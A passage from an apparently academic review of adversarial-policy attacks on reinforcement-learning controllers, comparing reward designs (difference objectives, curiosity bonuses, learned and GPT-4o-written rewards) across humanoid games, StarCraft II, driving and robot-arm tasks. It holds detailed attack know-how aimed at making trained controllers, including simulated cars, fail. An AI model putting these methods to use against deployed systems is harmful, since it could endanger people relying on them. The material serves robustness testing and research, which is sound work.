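In the games, IMAP combined policy coverage with the adaptive weight. The baseline was the attack of Gleave and colleagues, which uses a sparse win-or-lose reward. In You Shall Not Pass, IMAP raised the adversary's success rate from 59.64% to 83.91%. The baseline adversary lay on the ground, as in the original experiments, but the IMAP adversary learned to intercept the runner. In Kick and Defend, where the adversary is a goalie confined to a square in front of the goal, IMAP raised the success rate from 47.02% to 56.96%.

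The gain in You Shall Not Pass depends heavily on the baseline. Gleave and colleagues' blocker, the best of five training runs, won 86% of games without any bonus, slightly more than IMAP's. The rerun got 59.64%, and part of that gap may come from picking the best run. The bonus may have made a good attack easier to find in a given run, but these figures don't show that it led to an attack that training on the sparse reward alone couldn't find.

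For games, the coverage bonuses have two parts, one for the adversary's own states and one for the controller's. Giving all the weight to the controller's states worked about as well as an equal split. The success rate was only about 60%, the same as without a bonus, when all the weight was on the adversary's states. The bonus therefore has to reward reaching new controller states, not just new postures for the adversary.

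### Curiosity about the controller

An earlier attack, described in *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022), also used the controller to decide what counts as new. It measured novelty with random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the output of another whose random weights never change. The adversary receives the prediction error as a bonus. This error is large for unfamiliar inputs and, unlike a state-coverage bonus, shrinks by itself as they become familiar.

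Gong and colleagues did not feed these networks the raw observation. They trained another network to estimate the controller's future return and used its last hidden layer as the input, so that a state counts as new if it differs in ways that matter to the controller. The table gives the adversary's win rates:

| Game | No curiosity | Curiosity about raw observations | Curiosity about the controller |
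|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 76% | 79% | 84% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Sumo Humans | 43% | 44% | 46% |
| Sumo Ants | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Run to Goal, with ants | 3% | 10% | 27% |
| StarCraft II | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Each evaluation covered 100 games, so a difference of five points could easily be chance. The rise from 3% to 27% is unlikely to be chance, and it came in a game with four-legged bodies, where earlier attacks had mostly failed. A curiosity bonus won't help if the rules offer the adversary a safe way to avoid losing. In Sumo Ants, for example, a player can leave the arena for a draw, and the adversary learned to do that instead of risking a loss.

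IMAP's results in the four rooms show that a bonus can harm training. Gong and colleagues argue that the bonus cannot do so because PPO changes the policy only slightly in each update, but many small updates can still lead to the wrong behaviour.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *VCAT*, applied the same design to driving. The adversary drives a car that meets the controller's car at a junction, with a sparse reward and a curiosity weight of 0.2. Their ablation separates curiosity from the estimate of the controller's return, using the crash rate as the measure:

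| Scenario | Random starting positions | PPO | PPO with return estimate | PPO with return estimate and curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction without signals | 1.2% | 21.6% | 22.2% | 83.4% |
| Right turn at signals | 1.0% | 7.3% | 7.2% | 23.8% |
| Left turn at signals | 1.9% | 2.2% | 3.5% | 46.0% |

This is the strongest evidence that a novelty bonus can help an adversary learn from a sparse failure signal. In the left-turn scenario, ordinary PPO did barely better than random placement, and adding the return estimate alone hardly helped. The crash rate of the adversary with the bonus fell early in training before it rose, so a tester who stopped during the dip would have concluded that the bonus was harmful. Changing the learning algorithm can also help. In the right-turn scenario, two other algorithms did slightly better with the same sparse reward.

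Evidence from legged robots is weaker. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents its penalties on randomness as a way to spread the controller over more states, but its objective does not count the states visited. The attack lowered the reward of a simulated Aliengo quadruped by 34%, compared with 28% for the best gradient attack. For ANYmal, the reductions calculated from the raw scores are 37% and 31%. The paper reports 45% and 38% because it divides by the Aliengo's undisturbed reward. The attack was compared with random noise and attacks that did not train an adversary, so its advantage could come entirely from training one.

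### Looking for many failures instead of one

An adversary that explores widely during training still ends up with one policy, which may always cause the same failure. A tester who wants a list of weaknesses can instead train several adversaries, changing the failure term in the reward each time. *AED* (2025) does this without a novelty bonus. It has language models write three rewards for adversarial cars, one each for collisions from the left, the right and the rear. With one training run per reward, it found all three types or came close in every highway and roundabout setting. Three runs with a single hand-made reward found a narrower range of collisions.

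Quality-diversity search keeps an archive of different failures. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park, 2025) uses it to search for terrain on which a controller for Cassie, a two-legged robot, performs badly. The search varies 64 numbers that describe the terrain, without training an adversary. It scores each terrain over 20 runs by five penalties: errors in forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, hard footfalls, and stumbles. Each terrain goes into a cell of the archive according to the mix of penalties and whether the robot's pelvis hit the ground. A new terrain replaces an old one in the same cell only if it scores higher.

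This arrangement avoids the conflict between rewarding falls and rewarding prolonged stress. In a single ranking, a terrain on which the robot struggles for the full 20 seconds could replace one that topples it early. The archive puts the two in different cells, so neither can replace the other. The score also subtracts up to 2 points from terrains that cause a collision in only some of the runs, which favours reliable failures.

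After about eight hours, the archive held 930 terrains, 598 of which had caused a collision in at least one run. Many of these probably expose the same weakness, because the cells differ only in the proportions of the penalties. But one terrain revealed a fault that Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues had not expected. On a raised platform of a particular width, the controller consistently turned the robot to one side. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies the same approach to robot models that act on camera images and written instructions.

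## When the controller's reward is unknown or not opposed to the attacker's

An exploration bonus helps an adversary find attacks, but the main term of its reward determines which attack is best. That term is easy to choose in a zero-sum game, where one side wins exactly what the other loses, but many games are not zero-sum. In Sumo Ants, a draw gives both players −1,000, the same as a defeat, so an adversary that maximises its own score has no reason to hold out for a draw, even though a draw denies the controller its win. In the strategy game StarCraft II, both players earn points for gathering resources and killing enemy units, so both can score well for most of a game.

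When the controller's reward is not opposed to the adversary's, raising the adversary's return and lowering the controller's are separate aims. An attacker that does not know the controller's reward has to build the main term of its own reward from something else.

### Raising one return while lowering the other

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, train the adversary to maximise the difference between the two expected returns:

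$$J = V^{\text{adv}} - V^{\text{ctrl}}$$

In a zero-sum game $V^{\text{ctrl}} = -V^{\text{adv}}$, so $J$ is just twice the adversary's return and the best attack stays the same. (The humanoid's adversary in the section on costs had a joint objective of this kind.) In other games the difference can change how the adversary ranks the outcomes. These are the final rewards in two of the games they attacked:

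| Outcome | Adversary | Controller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo: the adversary wins | 1,000 | −1,000 | 2,000 |
| Sumo: draw | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Sumo: the controller wins | −1,000 | 1,000 | −2,000 |
| You Shall Not Pass: runner stopped, blocker standing | 1,000 | −1,000 | 2,000 |
| You Shall Not Pass: runner stopped, blocker on the ground | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| You Shall Not Pass: runner gets through | −1,000 | 1,000 | −2,000 |

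Under the difference objective, a draw in Sumo scores halfway between a loss and a win, rather than the same as a loss. The adversary in Sumo Ants learned to leave the arena for a draw, like the curiosity-driven one in the previous section, and avoided losing in about 88% of games. Hiding the adversary from the controller barely changed the result, so the attack exploits the rules rather than the controller's network. A tester who wants to learn about the controller should decide what a draw is worth before using this objective.

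The attacker needs the controller's reward at every step, but not the controller's weights or observations. Because the controller is frozen, a second value network can estimate the controller's return from what the attacker observes. Each of the attacker's actions then has two advantages, one for each side, which measure how much better than expected that side did after the action. If an action brings the attacker 2 more than expected and the controller 3 more, training on the attacker's reward alone makes that action more likely, while training on the attacker's reward minus the controller's makes it less likely.

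With $\rho$ as the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, the full objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\text{clip}(\rho)A^{\text{adv}},\ \rho A^{\text{adv}}\big) - \min\big(\text{clip}(\rho)A^{\text{ctrl}},\ \rho A^{\text{ctrl}}\big)\Big]$$

where the clip keeps $\rho$ within 20% of 1 in a typical setting. Guo and colleagues derive it from a proof that each update leaves the difference no smaller than before. As printed, however, the formula loses part of PPO's caution. PPO's cap on further credit comes from adding the smaller of two values, and subtracting the smaller value removes it. Suppose an action lowers the controller's return by 1 and has already become 50% more likely. The second half then contributes 1.5 instead of the capped 1.2, and it keeps growing with $\rho$. Subtracting the larger value would restore the cap.

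The method still worked well in practice. Averaged over six runs per game, its win rate exceeded that of the win-or-lose attack by 8 percentage points in Kick and Defend, 24 in You Shall Not Pass and 15 in Sumo Humans. In StarCraft II, its average win rate peaked at 98%, compared with 31% for an adversary that maximised only its own game reward. The update rule also mattered, since a simpler way of optimising the same difference won far fewer games in all five environments and never won or drew in StarCraft II.

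Guo and colleagues also tried dropping the adversary's own return and only minimising the controller's. In the two Sumo games, this was about as good as the full objective, or better, at keeping the controller from winning. In StarCraft II it failed completely. The players start in opposite corners of the map, and an adversary that isn't rewarded for building its own economy reaches the enemy base without an army. So the sign-reversed reward can be enough when the adversary starts within reach of the controller, but not when it must first build the means to attack. Guo and colleagues also expect a problem in driving, where such an adversary would crash into the other car without regard for its own safety.

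The stronger attack was also more useful for retraining controllers. A StarCraft II controller retrained against the new adversary avoided losing in 89% of games against it and 99% against the older adversary. A controller retrained against the older adversary avoided losing in 87% of games against that adversary but only 4% against the new one.

### Rewarding a change in the controller's actions

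A largely overlapping team had earlier tried to describe what a successful attack does to the controller. A controller trained by self-play usually picks a good action, so making it do something different should usually hurt it. Wu, Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a term for this to PPO's objective, while the adversary keeps its ordinary win-or-lose reward:

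$$\lambda_t\,\Big(\|\hat a_{t+1} - a_{t+1}\|_1 - \|\hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1}\|_1\Big)$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ and $a_{t+1}$ are the controller's observation and action at the next step, and the hats mark what they would have been if the adversary had acted differently. The term favours small changes to the observation that cause large changes in the action. For example, a twist of the adversary's arm that shifts the observation by 0.2 and the action by 1.5 scores 1.3, while a lunge that shifts the observation by 2.0 and the action by 1.5 scores −0.5.

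The attacker can't replay the game to find the hatted values, so it trains two networks on recorded play. One predicts the next observation and the other imitates the controller. The attacker must see the controller's observations and actions, but not its reward or weights. Replacing the imitation network with the controller's actual network barely changed the results.

The weight $\lambda_t$ depends on how much the controller is reacting to the adversary at that moment. The method feeds the imitation network the full observation, then only the parts that describe the adversary, scaled by their estimated importance. The weight is $1/(1+I)$, where $I$ is the difference between the two resulting actions. It is 1 when the adversary's position alone explains the controller's action, and 0.2 when $I = 4$.

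In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won about 60% of games with the extra term and about 50% without it, averaged over eight runs. With the term, it reached a 50% win rate after 11 million steps instead of 20 million. In a simulated game of Pong, the term raised the win rate from 90% to 100%. But the term brought no improvement in You Shall Not Pass with any of three constant weights, and the win rate fell to about 40% with random importance scores. This is probably because the term rewards the adversary for changing the runner's actions even when the change does no harm. For example, a runner can swing its arms differently and stay just as steady.

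### Scoring visible paths to failure

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker with less access. Their adversaries are bystanders, such as StarCraft II soldiers that belong to neither army or extra cars on a motorway. These agents take no part in the controller's task and have no access to its reward. They observe only their own surroundings during an episode, though the attacker learns the outcome at the end.

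The attacker starts by listing visible ways in which the task can fail. Peng and colleagues use two, damage to the controller's units and delay to its task, and combine them with weights set by hand:

$$r^{\text{adv}}_t = w_{\text{damage}}\,r^{\text{damage}}_t + w_{\text{delay}}\,r^{\text{delay}}_t$$

A bystander often can't measure either one from where it stands. The second version of the reward therefore uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to estimate a reward $\hat r_t$ from the adversaries' own observations. After each episode, training adjusts the network to reduce

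$$\Big(R_{\text{end}} - \sum_t \hat r_t\Big)^2$$

where $R_{\text{end}}$ is zero if the controller completed its task and large if it did not. By the paper's own rules, this target contains no step rewards for damage or delay. The network has to work out for itself which moments lead to failure.

If the estimates add up to $R_{\text{end}}$ in every episode, the adversary's undiscounted return is the same as with a single reward at the end. The best attack therefore stays the same, much as it does with a potential. With discounting, attacks whose effects show early gain a little. The loss doesn't determine how the reward is spread over the episode. If $R_{\text{end}}$ is 10, the network could assign 4 to the loss of the first soldier and 6 to a blocked retreat, or all 10 to the last step. Both assignments have zero error, but only the first helps the adversary learn.

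On four StarCraft II maps, the attack cut the controllers' win rates from between 95% and 100% to between 0% and 10%. On a simulated motorway the rate fell from 100% to 12%, and at a junction from 72% to 28%. Peng and colleagues also trained the same bystanders with what they call the traditional reward, which they describe as the negative of the controller's. The table gives the approximate fall in the controller's win rate, in percentage points:

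| Task | Estimated reward | Traditional reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight soldiers against eight | 80 | 20 |
| Mixed teams of ten | 80 | 15 |
| Six units against eight stronger ones | 90 | 90 |
| Motorway | 90 | 25 |
| Junction | 45 | 30 |

On the first map, with two adversaries, training converged after 2 million episodes with the estimated reward and after 18 million with the traditional one. The adversary that converged faster was also more effective, unlike in the quadruped ablation.

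The second column also helps to show how much of the damage comes from the bystanders' mere presence, which might disrupt a battle because the controllers never trained with them around. On the first map, bystanders trained with the traditional reward lowered the win rate by only 20 points, so their presence probably explains little of the 80-point drop under the other reward. On the third map, both rewards lowered it by 90 points, and random bystanders might have done nearly as well.

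The hand-weighted reward for damage and delay did about as well as the estimated one on the mixed-team map but worse on the eight-soldier map and the motorway. An attacker who can observe the whole scene could therefore start with the hand-weighted version, which needs no extra network.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

Damage and delay are easy to count, but some failures are easier to recognise than to define. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, let someone compare pairs of short recordings and say which is closer to the behaviour they want to cause. A network $\hat r$ then learns a reward that agrees with the answers. If the learned rewards in two recordings add up to $R_0$ and $R_1$, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

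$$P = \frac{e^{R_0}}{e^{R_0} + e^{R_1}}$$

With $R_0 = 2$ and $R_1 = 1$, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 73%. If the person does prefer the first, the training loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$. If not, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the two sums to better match the person's answer.

With this formula, the labels can't determine whether a typical step has a positive or negative reward. Adding 1 to the reward of every step adds the same amount to both recordings, since they are equally long, so $P$ stays the same. This is harmless when all episodes have the same length. But if a fall ends the episode, the designer has to set the sign separately, for instance by shifting the learned reward so that every step before a fall has a negative reward.

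RAT attacks sensor readings, and its adversary does not maximise the learned reward directly. Training has three parts, which run side by side:

1. The reward network learns from the labels.
2. An "intention policy" learns to control the robot itself and maximise the learned reward. It shows what the attacker would do with full control.
3. The adversary learns false readings that make the controller choose the actions the intention policy would choose. A further network gives more weight to the states that matter most for success.

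The third part follows gradients through the controller's network, so the attacker needs that network but not the reward behind it.

Bai and colleagues tested this on controllers for a simulated robot arm. In eight tasks the adversary had to make the arm move an object to the wrong place, and in eight more it had to make the arm do the opposite of what it had learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it. The comparison is SA-RL, the learned attack on sensor readings described earlier, retrained to maximise either the learned reward or the true reward for the target behaviour. These are success rates averaged over the eight tasks in each group:

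| Attack | Wrong place | Opposite behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random readings | 0% | 1% |
| SA-RL, learned reward | 13% | 14% |
| SA-RL, true reward | 63% | 24% |
| RAT, learned reward | 85% | 91% |

SA-RL rarely produced the opposite behaviour even with a perfect reward, because it struggled to find that behaviour. The intention policy solves this by demonstrating it. When Bai and colleagues removed the intention policy, success on four tasks fell from 81–99% to 0–22%. Removing the state weights lowered success by at most 11 percentage points and raised it slightly on one task. RAT's results are therefore stronger evidence for giving the adversary an example to copy than for learning its reward from preferences.

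The number of labels differed between tasks. All the wrong-place tasks used 9,000 labels, and success ranged from 73% to 98%. The opposite-behaviour tasks used fewer:

| Labels | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Close window | 99% |
| 3,000 | Close drawer | 92% |
| 5,000 | Open window, open tap, close tap | 78%, 82%, 96% |
| 7,000 | Open drawer, lock door, unlock door | 86%, 99%, 99% |

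So 1,000 labels can be enough for an easy target, and success did not rise steadily with the number of labels. But the number of labels differed from task to task, and the harder tasks may have received more, so we can't tell from these figures how much extra labels help on a given task.

The labels also came from a script that made no mistakes. A person taking five seconds per comparison would need 12.5 hours to produce 9,000 labels, and some would be wrong. If a tester can write a script that ranks recordings reliably, that script may already contain most of a usable reward. Preferences would be most useful for targets that are hard to express in code, and RAT's success rates on the arm don't show how well it works for those targets.

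### Letting a language model write the reward

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, hand the design of the reward to a language model, GPT-4o. Their method, ARCS, first searches for a good reward:

1. The model receives a description of the game, the list of observable quantities and the aim of the attack, and writes four candidate rewards as program code.
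2. Each candidate trains its own adversary for a limited time, while the software records the win rate and the size of every reward term.
3. A second instance of the model reads these records and picks the best candidate.
4. The first instance receives that candidate's code and records, with advice such as rescaling a term that dominates the total, and writes four new versions.

Four rounds take 32 calls to the model and 16 training runs. The winning reward then trains the final adversary.

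The appendix prints the final code for three games. For You Shall Not Pass, the reward comes to

$$r^{\text{adv}} = 12\,\big(\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big) + 0.3\,g^{\text{adv}} - 0.1\,g^{\text{ctrl}} + B - 0.0008\sum_j a_j^2$$

where $g^{\text{adv}}$ and $g^{\text{ctrl}}$ are the game's own rewards for the two players, $B$ is 15 for a win and −6 for a loss, and the last term penalises effort. The potential $\Phi$ combines a score for standing with a score for being in the runner's way. Standing has a weight of 0.7 while the adversary is losing every game, falling to 0.3 as it improves.

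The model thus arrived at potential-based shaping, but its reward also contains the controller's reward, $g^{\text{ctrl}}$. An attacker who doesn't know the controller's reward could not run this code, although Jiang and colleagues present ARCS as a black-box attack. With the game rewards in the first table of this section, the two game terms add up to 400 if the blocker stops the runner and stays standing, 100 if it stops the runner from the ground, and −400 if the runner gets through. Unless the software rescales the game rewards first, these amounts are much larger than the model's own bonus of 15 and the shaping, so the written reward is mostly a weighted version of the difference that Guo and colleagues maximise, with some guidance added. The code for Kick and Defend even includes the plain difference, multiplied by 0.4.

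The code for Sumo Humans contains mistakes. One part of its potential rises when the opponent stands more upright than the adversary, when it should fall. Another part is meant to reward the adversary when the opponent is low, but it uses the same opponent position for the start and end of each step, so it almost cancels out. The attack still worked, probably because both parts have small weights, but a designer should read generated code before drawing conclusions from the adversary's behavior.

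### Extra reward at critical states

The second stage of ARCS adds a reward at the moments when a mistake would cost the controller most. To find them, a separate network chooses between 20 and 40 states at which to replace the controller's action with a random one, and it learns to choose those that lower the controller's return most. The adversary then continues training with

$$R = r^{\text{adv}} + 0.3\,(\Delta a - \Delta o)\,[\text{critical state}]$$

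where the bracket is 1 at a critical state and 0 elsewhere. $\Delta a$ and $\Delta o$ are estimates of how far the adversary has shifted the controller's action and observation, as in the term used by Wu and colleagues. The difference is in the timing. The older term has the most weight when the controller is reacting to the adversary, and this one applies when a wrong action would do the most harm.

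The choice of states matters. In Sumo Humans, the controller failed in 65% of games without interference, 68% with random actions at random states, and 88% with the same number of random actions at critical states. The other five environments gave similar results. This confirms that errors at critical states are harmful, but it doesn't show that the adversary can cause them, because the experimenters changed the controller's actions directly.

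### Four rewards on the same tasks

Jiang and colleagues also provide a direct comparison of reward types. They trained adversaries in three humanoid games and three driving scenarios with a sparse win-or-lose reward, the joint objective of Guo and colleagues, and the written reward with and without the critical-state stage. The attack success rates were:

| Task | Win or lose | Joint objective | Written reward | Written reward and critical states |
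|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Kick and Defend | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Motorway merge | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Motorway exit | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Cut-in from a slip road | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On all six tasks, the written reward does best, followed by the joint objective and then the sparse reward. The joint objective adds 12 points on average over the sparse reward, and the written reward adds another 11. The written reward helps most in driving, where it adds 10 to 18 points over the joint objective, compared with 6 to 9 in the humanoid games.

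The comparison is fairer than one between papers, but it still favours the written reward, which was chosen from 16 candidates, each tested against the same controller. The other two had no such search. Trying the joint objective 16 times with different weights or learning rates might close some of the gap.

Training at critical states also improved the adversaries with the two older rewards, by 3 to 8 points, so the benefit doesn't depend on the written reward. But the table compares each adversary before and after this extra stage, and an equally long stage without the critical-state reward might have helped too. The table also gives no spread between runs, so differences of this size are hard to interpret.

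### Why the same reward scores 51% and 86%

In You Shall Not Pass, the sparse win-or-lose reward succeeds in 51% of games in this table, but Gleave and colleagues reported 86%. The gap can't be due to the controller, because Gleave and colleagues attacked the only runner released for that game, and Wu and colleagues got only slightly more than 50% against the same runner. It can't be due to shorter training either, because Wu and colleagues' rerun lasted 20 million steps, the same as the original.

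Guo and colleagues ran the sparse attack with the original code and settings, and it won about 52% of games, which is close to the 51% found previously. Their joint objective won about 74%, the same as in the table above.

The most likely cause, as in the comparison with IMAP in the previous section, is how each paper chose which runs to report. The 86% is the best of five runs, while Guo and colleagues averaged six and Wu and colleagues averaged eight. Wu and colleagues attribute their lower figure to the choice of initial states, to which this kind of training is sensitive. For example, suppose one run in three produces an attack that wins 86% of games, and the others produce attacks that win 35%. The average is then 52%, but the best of five runs reaches 86% with a probability of $1-(2/3)^5 = 0.87$.

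Another result from Guo and colleagues fits this explanation. In a separate test of whether attacks carry over to other opponents, their sparse-reward adversary avoided losing to its original runner in 84% of games. These were all wins, because this game has no draws. Adversaries trained with the same reward won 52% of games in the first test, perhaps because the second test used one of the better runs.

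Reporting the best run instead of the average may therefore raise the success rate by about 35 points here. Replacing the sparse reward with the full ARCS method raises it by 34 points in the same game. Comparing success rates from two papers is therefore almost no help in judging which reward is better, unless both papers report the same statistic over a similar number of runs.

For a tester who needs only one working attack, five runs with the sparse reward take less compute than a search through 16 candidate rewards. A researcher comparing rewards should give each the same number of runs and amount of tuning, and report the average and spread as well as the best result.
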